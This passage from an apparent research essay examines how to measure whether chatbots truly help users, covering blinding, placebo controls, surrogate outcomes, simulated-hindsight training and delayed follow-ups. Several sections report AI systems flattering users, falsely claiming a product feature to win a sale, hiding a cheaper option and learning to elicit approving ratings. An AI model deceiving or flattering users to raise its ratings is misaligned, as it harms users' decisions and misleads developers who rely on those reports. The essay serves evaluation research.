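Alternatively, both results may be roughly right for the treatments they covered. Acupuncture involves needles, repeated close contact and an ancient theory, all of which may raise expectations. In MetaBLIND, 12 of the 18 meta-analyses of patients' reports concerned drugs, and only one concerned complementary medicine. The 0.17 from the two trials without acupuncture is compatible with MetaBLIND. An earlier comparison of arthritis trials, which Hróbjartsson and colleagues discuss, also fits this explanation. It found a difference of 0.15 overall but 0.71 for non-drug treatments.

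Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) later synthesized 41 studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* and concluded that unblinded patients probably cause large overestimates, with a ratio of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48). This result almost certainly comes from the same 12 trials and isn't independent confirmation, because 0.56 standard deviations and its interval convert to exactly these figures. For unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, they reported a ratio of 0.69 and rated the evidence as highly certain, although Moustgaard and colleagues had found 1.01.

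None of these estimates comes from chatbots. Chatbots, like acupuncturists, give people personal attention, and users may have strong beliefs about them. But a user may have only one short chat, and in the three trials with only one or two sessions, the excess was 0.34, with an interval that included zero. Developers have no good reason to subtract 0.56, or 0.05, from users' ratings, but they can measure the bias in their own products instead.

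### Why talking treatments resist blinding

In *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, Blease (2018) describes the placebo in a trial as a control that ideally matches the treatment in everything except the ingredient under test. A drug company can make an inert pill that looks like the real one, but a therapist has to know which method to use, and the patient hears the therapist use it.

It is also hard to say which parts of therapy are the active ingredient. In *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, Enck and Zipfel (2019) point out that a doctor's time and empathy are background factors in a drug trial but part of the treatment in therapy. Giving the control group an equally kind listener would therefore cancel out part of therapy's measured effect, but patients would notice if the listener were cold.

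Participants can also work out which treatment they got. Psychedelic drugs are the clearest example, because someone who takes a full dose of psilocybin usually notices changes in perception within a few hours, and someone who takes an inert pill does not. Researchers can give the control group a low dose or another drug with noticeable effects, but many participants may still guess correctly. According to Enck and Zipfel, such guesses tend to improve the treated group's results and worsen those of the disappointed control group, so the treatment looks more effective than it is.

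It is uncertain how much a lack of blinding distorts the results of therapy trials. Enck and Zipfel cite a meta-analysis of depression treatments in which drugs, tested in blinded trials, came out slightly ahead of therapies, tested in unblinded ones. They infer that a lack of blinding distorts therapy results less than drug results. But the drugs' true advantage may have been larger than the measured one, which was reduced by the bias in favour of therapy.

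Regular users of a chatbot could recognise a new version from its tone or the length of its replies. Researchers can check for this by asking users, after two or three replies, to guess which version they have. A correct guess at that point is more likely to come from the chatbot's style than one at the end of the chat, when someone may guess "the new one" because they feel much better.

Chatbots avoid one problem with sham therapy, which is that a human therapist knows the treatment is a sham and may put less effort into it. Blease suggested that avatars might one day let researchers control qualities such as warmth. Researchers can now give two chatbots the same instructions about tone and length and vary only one technique, such as helping the user plan a next step. They would still need to check that the conversations were equally warm, because changing one instruction can affect the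 rest of a reply.

### What chatbot trials use as controls

Many trials of mental health chatbots use controls that don't try to match the experience of using a chatbot. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists the controls in an earlier review of 32 studies. Thirteen studies used a passive control, such as a waiting list, nine used an active control, eight provided information, and only one used a control designed to match attention.

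Trials of newer chatbots have also used waiting lists. In a trial at Dartmouth College, a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than a waiting list did (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025). A 12-week trial with Israeli university students compared an AI platform with weekly group therapy and a waiting list (PsyPost, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*). The platform brought modest improvements in self-reported anxiety and depression (Baranwal, *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students*, 2026). People on a waiting list know that they are waiting, so comparisons with a waiting list can't separate a chatbot's effects from the effects of people's expectations.

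In *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.59. They left out trials in which the control group also had a chatbot. That is reasonable for asking whether chatbots help, but those trials could best show whether the content of the replies matters.

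Comparing results across trials with different controls doesn't solve this. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 standard deviations more than self-help books in five studies, but by only 0.19 more than waiting lists in three. The studies probably differed in other ways, such as how ill the participants were, because otherwise these results would imply that people improve more on a waiting list than with a self-help book.

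*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) describes a stricter comparison. In the three-week trial, 44 people used a therapy chatbot, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only answered questionnaires. On the main depression scale, the therapy chatbot group did better than the questionnaire-only group by 0.47 standard deviations, and the ChatGPT group did better by 0.44. The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly on any outcome.

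This result has at least three possible explanations. Both chatbots may have helped by giving people a chance to talk, or they may have raised expectations, since participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves. Or the therapy chatbot may have been somewhat better, but the groups were too small to show it. On a second depression scale, neither chatbot did clearly better than the questionnaires.

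The main weakness of active controls is that the control may also help, so finding no difference doesn't mean that the treatment is useless. Enck and Zipfel give the example of "befriending", friendly visits from professionals, which researchers have used as a control for therapy but which can itself bring improvement. The hobby chats with GPT-4o had the same weakness, because they included advice too. A weak control creates the opposite problem. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, warn that a chatbot can look better than it is when the control is a dull information page. They suggest that a good control may have to match the chatbot in time, attention, appearance and interactivity.

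Makers of other health apps have built such controls. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 blinded trials of digital treatments. Most of the control groups used software that looked like the treatment but contained, for example, general health information instead of therapy exercises. Participants were blinded in 22 of the trials. Depression in the placebo groups improved by 0.44 standard deviations. That improvement includes N, and people on waiting lists for therapy improve by a similar amount. But more than half of the digital trials recruited people who weren't patients and may have had less room to improve, so it's hard to tell from this comparison how much the placebos themselves helped.

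A sham app can be convincing. *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* reports that all but one participant believed the app was a real treatment, although their depression and quality of life did not change significantly. A sham conversation is harder to design, because a chatbot that listens and replies sensibly already does much of what a supportive chatbot does. Even ordinary online material can be a strong control. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* describes recent work in which collections of popular online content did less than 0.15 standard deviations worse than purpose-built digital tools.

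A sham control also changes what users expect. Enck and Zipfel cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which patients responded better when they were certain to get a real drug than when they might get a placebo. People who open a chatbot at home have no reason to suspect a sham, so they may benefit more than people in a blinded trial. A developer needs a comparison with ordinary life to measure how much the whole product helps, and a closely matched control to find out which part of a reply helps.

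### Separating the model from its label

Comparing two versions of a chatbot is easier to blind than comparing a chatbot with nothing, because everyone gets a conversation. The developer can assign the versions at random and show all users the same name. Users' expectations are then equal on average across the two groups, as long as users can't tell which version they have.

If a company trains a reward model on pooled reports about an old model and a newly announced one, the reward model may score the new model's style higher because of improvements that came from the announcement.

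The developer can also measure the effect of the announcement by varying the label users see independently of the model version they get. Greenwald and colleagues used a similar design when they switched the labels on self-help tapes. In the following invented example, 2,000 users start a chat at 8 on the distress scale. The developer randomly assigns 500 to each combination of model and label, and records how far their distress has fallen by the end of the chat.

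| Average fall in distress (invented) | Users told "standard model" | Users told "new, improved model" |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| New model | 2.9 | 3.5 |

To find the label effect, we compare the columns within each row and average the differences. To find the model effect, we compare the rows within each column:

$$\text{label effect}=\frac{(3.2-2.6)+(3.5-2.9)}{2}=0.6$$

$$\text{model effect}=\frac{(2.9-2.6)+(3.5-3.2)}{2}=0.3$$

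Random assignment makes N cancel out. With an openly announced launch, comparing 2.6 with 3.5 would have shown an improvement of 0.9 points, but two-thirds of that would have been due to the label. If individual falls have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the earlier examples, each effect has a margin of error of about 0.14.

The label might also matter more for one model than the other. If the last figure in the table were 4.1, the label would add 0.6 points for the old model and 1.2 for the new one. This could happen if trusting users wrote more openly and the new model made better use of what they wrote. The margin of error for the difference between the two label effects is about 0.28, twice the margin for an average effect, so detecting such a difference takes four times as many users as detecting an average effect of the same size.

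The label effect isn't all reporting bias, because expecting help can bring real relief. A label can also change the conversation, as it did when people wrote more warmly to a chatbot described as caring about them. To estimate reporting bias alone, the researchers could show the label only after the last reply, just before the rating. The label couldn't then affect the conversation, so any difference in ratings would come mainly from how users judged it.

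Both designs give some users false information, so they are better suited to study volunteers than to everyone who uses the app. Telling volunteers beforehand that a label may be wrong would be more honest but would also weaken the label's effect.

### Who should collect and judge the outcome?

A chatbot that asks "do you feel better now?" is both provider and assessor. Moving the question to a separate form and telling users that the chatbot won't see their answer separates the two roles, but it doesn't blind the users.

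Assessors who haven't seen the conversation are less influenced by gratitude than users are. If a student used a chatbot to learn algebra, a teacher could mark her answers to new problems without knowing which version of the chatbot she had used. The student should do these problems without AI, partly because the style of AI-written work could reveal the version. Someone could also review a program without knowing which version the user had.

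To measure distress, an interviewer who doesn't know which group the user is in could call her and ask about sleep, concentration and contact with other people. The user might reveal her group by accident, for example by mentioning what the chatbot suggested, so the researchers should ask her not to describe the chat. Blinding the interviewer removes bias from the interviewer's judgement but not from the user's account, on which the interviewer largely depends.

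A language model could also be the assessor, but it should see only the later work or interview. If it reads the whole conversation, an assistant's claim that the user sounds much calmer could influence its score, just as it could influence the user's.

### What users can't help seeing

Users have to read the replies they rate, which limits what blinding can add. Hiding the version equalises the bias that users bring to any reply (D₀), but not the bias that a particular reply creates (D₁). The model effect in the example is therefore still

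$$0.3=\Delta B+\Delta D_1$$

If the new model flatters users more, all 0.3 points could be reporting bias. The users in OpenAI's comparison tests who seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o would still have read its flattery without knowing which model they were using.

Hiding the version adds little when a developer compares replies to the same prompt, because D₀ cancels out in that comparison. It is more useful for deciding whether to release a new model, or for pooling reports on different models. Independent assessors are more useful against flattery than hiding the version, provided they judge something flattery can't easily improve, such as a test score.

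A developer can also test the effect of flattery. Chat text is easy to edit, so researchers could randomly give users either a full reply or the same reply without the sentence that tells the woman she was entirely right about her sister. This comes close to Blease's ideal of a control that lacks only one ingredient. The difference in ratings would show how much the sentence raises reported improvement, and an assessor's later judgement could show whether it also helps. If the sentence raised ratings by half a point but made no difference to how users were coping, the developer would have good reason not to reward it.

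That works only for flattery that can be removed without changing the advice. Flattery can also consist of accepting the woman's whole account of the quarrel and basing the advice on it. Removing that flattery would mean writing different advice, so the two replies in the trial would differ in much more than flattery.

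## What would delayed outcome measures add, and how could training use them?

A reply that takes the woman's side against her sister may cause harm only when the sisters next speak. Neither she nor an independent assessor can know on the night of the chat how that conversation will go. The developer can find out more by asking her later.

### What waiting changes

A user's report at the end of a conversation often contains a prediction. A user who says "that's a great plan" is guessing how a phone call will go, and one who says "now I get it" is guessing how they will do on the next algebra problem. A week later, the user has made the call or tried the problem and can say what happened. Any good feeling from a friendly goodbye has probably faded by then too.

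But untreated people keep improving for months, so a developer who surveys users a month later without a comparison group may credit the chatbot with even more recovery than if they had used reports from the end of the conversation. Waiting also doesn't make up for a lack of random assignment, because replies that the old policy gave mostly to people with passing troubles will still look better than they are.

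Other events during the month also add noise. In the earlier example, a developer needed about 1,000 conversations with each style of reply to detect a 0.2-point difference in distress at the end of a chat. If half of that difference fades within a month and the standard deviation grows from 1.6 points to 2, the developer will need about 6,300 conversations per style.

After a month, users are also more likely to misremember whether a chat helped, so it is even more important to ask how distressed they are now.

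Dropout may be the most serious problem. Suppose a developer randomly gives 1,000 users a planning reply and 1,000 a flattering one, and half of each group are better a month later. After the planning reply, 40% of users answer the survey, whether or not they are better. After the flattering reply, 40% of those who are better answer, but only 20% of the rest do, because some feel misled and have deleted the app. In the flattering group, the developer hears from 200 users who are better and 100 who aren't, so the reply seems to have left 67% of users better off instead of 50%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people drop out after it. The developer could try harder to reach a random sample of those who didn't answer, and see how they differ from those who did.

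### Early signs and later outcomes

Because follow-up is slow, researchers often look for a surrogate, which is an early and cheap measure they can use in place of the later outcome that matters. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for death.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a person's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the later outcome. For a chatbot, this means

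$$P(\text{better later}\mid \text{report},\ \text{policy})=P(\text{better later}\mid \text{report})$$

A user who reports relief must therefore be equally likely to be better later, whichever policy wrote the replies. Surrogates rarely meet this standard exactly. The trial-planning guide *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

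This invented example shows what can happen when the condition fails. A developer randomly assigns users to policy A or policy B and asks them at the end of the chat whether they feel relief. A month later, the developer reaches all of them.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who report relief | 60% | 80% |
| Better later, among those who reported relief | 50% | 40% |
| Better later, among the rest | 20% | 15% |
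| Better later, all users | 38% | 35% |

The bottom row comes from 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38% and 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. Under both policies, users who report relief are more than twice as likely to be better later as those who don't. But more users report relief under policy B and fewer are better later, so a developer who checked only the correlation within each policy would wrongly conclude that relief is a good reward.

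Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this the surrogate paradox. They showed that a treatment can make the true outcome worse even when it improves a surrogate that itself improves that outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heart rhythms, which are associated with death from heart disease. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it significantly increased such deaths.

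Biased reporting alone can't produce such a reversal. If policy B had only made 20 more users in every 100 say they felt relief, 38% would still have been better later, and reported relief would still have predicted recovery, though less well. The 3-point fall means that policy B did less good than policy A, even though more of its users reported relief.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for spotting this danger. All of them apply to chatbots:

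- Could the treatment do harm that bypasses the surrogate? Policy B might comfort the woman but also persuade her to cut off her sister.
- Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? People with minor troubles may both report relief and recover, whatever the chatbot writes.
- Could the treatment improve the surrogate in people for whom the surrogate makes no difference? Relief may help someone who is too upset to pick up the phone, while policy B mainly brings relief to people who would have phoned anyway.

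### Combining several early measures

A single report leaves out a lot. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of a later outcome. Researchers use older data to learn how early outcomes and people's starting characteristics predict the later one. They then apply that prediction to everyone in a new experiment and compare the groups' averages. In a test on a job training experiment in California, employment rates in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

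*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's three assumptions. First, the people who got the treatment must not differ from the others in hidden ways, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early outcomes must together meet Prentice's condition. Third, they must predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data and in the new experiment.

Training a chatbot could make the last two assumptions false, because it changes how users come to report relief. Suppose the developer learns from policy A that 50% of users who report relief later get better, compared with 20% of the rest. If 80% of users report relief under policy B, the developer would predict that 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% get better. That is 6 points higher than under policy A, but the actual rate falls by 3 points. Adding more early measures, such as whether the user has decided what to do next, could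 capture more of a reply's lasting effect, but it would not remove hidden causes that affect both the early and the later outcomes.

### How often do early results mislead?

Online platforms have the most experience judging long-term effects from early data, because they run thousands of short experiments but care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that an effect rarely switches between positive and negative over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but agreement is easier to reach when many changes have no clear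 effect. The early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that clearly succeeded at 63 days.

Changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the rules that push clickbait down the feed. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

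Flattery is probably more like clickbait than a typical website change, because it appeals to users immediately and any harm comes later. The platforms also mostly compared early and late versions of the same measure, such as time spent. A user's relief tonight is a different measure from how well she copes next month, so there is less reason to expect the two to agree.

Sigerson and colleagues also warn that a surrogate can stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to raise it. If users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but the notification wouldn't affect the reasons active users used to stay. Similarly, a policy that learns to elicit reports of relief increases those reports without affecting whatever linked them to later improvement.

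### Training on simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model on later outcomes without waiting for them. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a second language model to simulate what happens after the conversation. A judge sees the simulated outcome before rating the conversation.

The method depends on a distinction between foresight value and hindsight value. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the screen the customer needs, and let U(s) be how well the customer will do in that state. In simplified form,

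$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim W}[U(s)]$$

Here b stands for what the customer believes after the chat, and W for the probabilities in the simulator, or "world model". Suppose the right television is worth +1 and the wrong one −1. A chatbot convinces the customer that there is a 90% chance the television is right, when the real chance is 10%. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the hindsight value, if the simulator is accurate, is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing the customer's beliefs, but this can't raise the hindsight value if W doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

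Liang and colleagues tested this mainly with a simulated shopping task. The language model Llama 3.1 70B plays a customer who needs a particular feature and chooses among three products. Only the chatbot can see the list of features, so the customer asks it questions and then buys one product or none. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. In one example, two televisions had the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. The cheaper one would score 1, and the more expensive one 0.77 (1,438/1,860). A chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television for $1,010, falsely claiming that it had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

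The training data came from the simulated customer, which visited two shops and said which had given better service. It judged straight after the conversation under immediate feedback, but under "partial hindsight" it first learned whether the chosen product met its needs. The researchers then trained small Llama models on these preferences.

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the true score fell. With one common reinforcement learning method, Llama 2 7B finally averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but −0.71 for the true score. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something that didn't meet their needs, and customers on average would have done better to buy nothing. Training with partial hindsight gave lower satisfaction (0.41) but a higher true score (0.18), so a developer who compared the two models by satisfaction would have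 chosen the worse one.

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people, who made imaginary purchases in ten scenarios. They randomly assigned each person to one version. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

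| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two models almost equally, although one led them to much worse choices. Their ratings of the model trained on immediate feedback did not detectably correlate with how well they had chosen.

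This is good evidence that ratings can miss a false claim that the user can't yet check. It is weaker evidence about delay, because people learned the outcome during a study that took about five minutes. They were also told whether the product met the one requirement the researchers had given them, so it isn't surprising that their second ratings followed the true score. Real buyers might never notice that a screen has the wrong resolution, or might like the television anyway.

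The chatbot could also exploit what partial hindsight left out. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained on hindsight mentioned only a $950 dishwasher, although another with the same racks cost $770. The customer bought the more expensive one and would have had no reason to complain. Seeing how a choice turned out doesn't show how the alternative would have turned out, which also makes benefit (B) hard to measure.

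### Can a simulator predict distress?

A simulator can be useful without being very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as its own simulator, the true score after reinforcement learning was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator doesn't reward the chatbot for deceiving users, because the simulator's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells them.

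That works for shopping because the conversation affects which television the customer buys, but not its screen resolution. How the woman feels next week, however, depends partly on what the chatbot wrote, so the simulator has to use the conversation to predict it. If the chatbot tells her she will soon feel lighter, that could lead the simulator to predict that she will. Training would then reward the chatbot for telling her so, much as it does when users themselves are persuaded.

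There is also no list of features to check the prediction against. When Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with people in ten scenarios, the simulator preferred the same shop as most participants every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. That is reassuring about shopping, but it has little bearing on whether a language model can predict who will be sleeping better in a month. If the model wrongly predicts that making a plan always helps, training will teach the assistant to steer every grieving user towards a plan, even without any manipulation.

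Simulated hindsight seems best suited to the parts of a conversation that can be checked without relying on the user's report. If a chatbot tells a user that a clinic is open on Sunday, or that her employer must give her leave, a simulator with access to the facts could show what would happen if she acted on that information. To learn whether she feels better, a developer still has to ask her. With enough real follow-up, the developer could test whether a simulator can predict her answer.

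### Following up real users

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to ask people to rate a chatbot's answer after they have acted on it. Its browser extension, BITE, recognises conversations on nine topics, such as travel, shopping and relationships, and asks the user for an initial rating. If a similarly worded email on the same topic, such as a hotel booking, later appears in the user's Gmail, BITE shows the original conversation and asks for a new rating. BITE collects ratings but doesn't train the chatbot.

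Eight people used the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 of their 182 recorded conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust in the answer changed 40 times, and 32 of those changes were decreases. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, and one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. She could not have known this when she first rated the answer.

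The overall fall in trust is weak evidence, though. It was barely significant (p = 0.045), and it was the only significant change among the five reported qualities. The ratings came from only eight people, and more than two-thirds of the conversations were about homework. One participant said the repeated questions had made her more critical of chatbots. Knowing how things turned out can also make an answer seem more obviously wrong than it was at the time.

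The 111 conversations without a second rating also matter. Suppose users still approved of 57 of the 71 answers they rated again, or 80%. Approval across all 182 could then be anywhere from 31%, if users would have rejected all the others, to 92%, if they would have accepted them all. Some ratings are missing because the extension looked only for emails, so it couldn't detect when a user acted on advice by, for example, talking to her sister in person.

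Developers can also watch what people do instead of asking them. *Learning through Discernment* suggests learning from purchases, returns, edits, repeated requests and cancellations. A shopper's polite thanks don't change whether she bought anything, and a return can reveal a fault she couldn't see during the chat. The idea is untested over long periods, and it suits shopping better than distress, where behavior is harder to interpret. For example, a user's call to her sister might be a good sign or the start of another argument.

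### Why coming back isn't the same as being better off

Retention, meaning whether a user returns, is the delayed outcome that companies can measure most easily. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, used retention to choose that signal. They also warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than hearts. A heart is attached to one message, but a user who returns after two weeks may have read hundreds, and may return for an unrelated reason, such as a new phone or a dull weekend. If 30% of users return, and changing one kind of reply would raise that by 0.1 percentage points, a randomised trial would need about 3.3 million users per group to detect the change reliably.

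Retention can also respond slowly. According to participants in the workshop, changes to what a social media platform shows people take about a month to reach half of their final effect on daily use. So a short test can understate both harm and benefit.

A larger problem with retention is that people return or stay away for different reasons. The woman may never open the app again because she and her sister are talking. Someone else may return every night because the chatbot has become a substitute for friends. Retention would count the first as a failure and the second as a success. In the month-long trial of warmer chatbots, the warm versions made people want more AI companionship but didn't improve their emotional health.

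Retention has some value as a measure, because people do leave products that repeatedly let them down. When Microsoft deliberately made its search engine Bing less relevant, users had to search more to find what they wanted, which looked like more engagement at first, but they gradually came back less often. Those users could tell that the results were poor, though. Retention is much less likely to reveal a false belief that a user is happy with.

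After withdrawing its sycophantic update, OpenAI promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," but it didn't say how long it would wait or what it would ask. Satisfaction with ChatGPT after three months could reflect habit or affection, whereas a question about the user's own life wouldn't have to mention ChatGPT.

### Correcting many reports with a few follow-ups

A developer can't follow up every conversation but doesn't need to. Statisticians have a method for combining cheap predictions about many people with accurate results for a few, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced under that name. The developer first predicts every user's later outcome from the immediate reports, then follows up a random sample to see how wrong the predictions are. The corrected estimate is the average prediction over everyone plus the average error in the sample:

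$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(z_j-f(x_j)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the prediction for a user, z is the outcome measured at follow-up, N is the number of conversations and n is the number followed up. If the predictions are too high on average, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are biased.

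Suppose policy B from the earlier example has 100,000 conversations. Based on policy A, the developer predicts that users who reported relief have a 50% chance of being better later and the rest have a 20% chance, for an overall average of 44%. The developer then follows up with 1,000 randomly chosen users, and all of them answer.

| | Number followed up | Better later |
|---|---|---|
| Reported relief | 820 | 328 |
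| Did not report relief | 180 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 355 |

For these 1,000 people, the average prediction is 0.82 × 50% + 0.18 × 20% = 44.6%, but only 35.5% are better. The average error is −9.1 points, so the corrected estimate is 44.0 − 9.1 = 34.9%, close to the true 35%. The correction also adjusts for a chance difference in the sample, where 82% reported relief instead of 80%.

Without the follow-up, the developer would have been very confident in a wrong estimate. With 100,000 conversations, the sampling error in the 44% is less than 0.1 points, so a standard confidence interval would be very narrow and far from 35%. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found the same problem in *Causal Judge Evaluation* when they used a language model's cheap scores to estimate the results of a more expensive judge. Standard 95% intervals based on the uncorrected scores missed the true value in all 50 runs.

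But the 100,000 reports add little to the 1,000 follow-ups. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of follow-ups needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the later outcome that the predictions explain. In this example R² is about 4%, so the reports save the developer about 40 of the 1,000 follow-ups. Predictions that also used the user's starting distress and the kind of problem might explain 30% and save 300.

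*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that developers can limit the damage from poor predictions by multiplying them by a weight, λ, in both terms of the formula. When λ = 0, the estimate uses only the follow-ups. But the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample of follow-ups. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proved that when there are few follow-ups and the predictions are only weakly correlated with the results, the weighted correction does worse than using the follow-ups alone.

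The method also doesn't replace a randomised comparison, because the 34.9% includes users who would have recovered anyway. Reliably detecting the 3-point difference between policies A and B would take about 3,800 answers per policy. If 39% of people answer, as in the study of BITE, the developer would have to invite nearly 10,000 people per policy, and differences between those who reply and those who don't could still bias the results.

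### Putting the correction into the reward

Subtracting 9 points from every prediction doesn't change which reply has the highest score, so it doesn't change what the policy learns. The developer needs to know which kinds of reply the predictions overrate. Suppose half of policy B's replies are flattering and half are not, assigned at random, and the follow-up gives these results:

| | Predicted to be better later | Actually better later |
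|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies | 48% | 33% |
| Other replies | 40% | 37% |
| All replies | 44% | 35% |

A reward based on the predictions scores flattering replies 8 points higher than the others, while one based on the follow-up scores them 4 points lower. The developer could therefore retrain the reward model to predict the later outcome from the reply as well as the user's report. This takes many more follow-ups than estimating one average, because the developer needs enough of them for each kind of reply. It also works only for kinds of reply the policy has already given to users.

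Some evidence from marketing suggests that training on a good prediction of the later outcome is worthwhile. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested rules for deciding which customers a company should target. A rule chosen to raise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, but a rule based on a surrogate index, which predicted 18-month revenue, did. Unlike a chatbot's replies, which training would adjust to raise the prediction, the customers did not change to raise it.

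Because the policy changes, the developer has to repeat the follow-up after each round of training. Zhao and Jiang (2026) explain in *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* that old conversations can't replace it, because they record how a user reacted to the reply she read, and nobody knows how she would have reacted to a different one. Their predictor was right more than 75% of the time about whether users of a sales assistant accepted an answer. But they warn that a policy trained against it could find replies that it wrongly predicts users will accept, and that new replies still need testing on people.

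Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a routine check. For each new policy, the developer collects a small sample of accurate results and tests whether the average prediction error is still zero. If it isn't, the developer corrects the predictions using new data or stops using them to estimate how well that policy does. In their test of five policies, the check flagged one they designed to be unhelpful, whose score the predictions overestimated by 0.31. The accurate results came from GPT-5, not from users followed up later, so the test supports the statistical method but can't show that users' reports predict lasting benefit.

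Training can also go wrong when the average error is zero. If the predictions overrate flattering replies by 6 points and underrate equally common honest ones by 6, the errors cancel out, but the reward still favours flattery. The developer should check the error separately for each kind of reply that training has made more common.

The delay limits how closely training can follow real outcomes. Cursor releases a new version of its coding model every five hours, so results from a month ago would describe a model more than a hundred versions old. A slower schedule is more realistic. The developer could train on quick signals for a while, follow up with users of one fixed version, retrain the reward model on the results, and check the next version before releasing it widely.

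### Cost, consent and privacy

If each completed survey cost $5, comparing policies A and B would cost about $38,000, which is modest for a large company. Waiting a month before each major release may be harder to accept than the expense when competitors don't wait.

The bigger burden is on users, who have to let the developer link an intimate conversation to how they are doing weeks later. A notification reading "How are things with your sister?" could reveal that conversation to anyone who sees the phone, so the message should not mention the topic or the user's distress. Some users will reply that they are much worse, and the developer needs a way to offer them help.

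The developer should ask for consent before the chat begins. If it asks at the end, people who liked the replies are more likely to agree, and the chatbot could learn to produce replies that make people agree. Even with consent requested beforehand, the results will describe only people willing to take part. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for consent in stages. Their extension kept browsing records on the user's computer and, after each follow-up, asked whether the user would share the records from the period between the chat and the email. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses.

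The developer needs to keep less data for the correction formula than for retraining the reward model. The formula uses only two numbers for each person followed up, the prediction and the later outcome, so the developer could delete the conversation once it has made the prediction. To retrain the reward model, the developer must keep the text, or at least a record of the kind of reply the user received, until the follow-up is complete.
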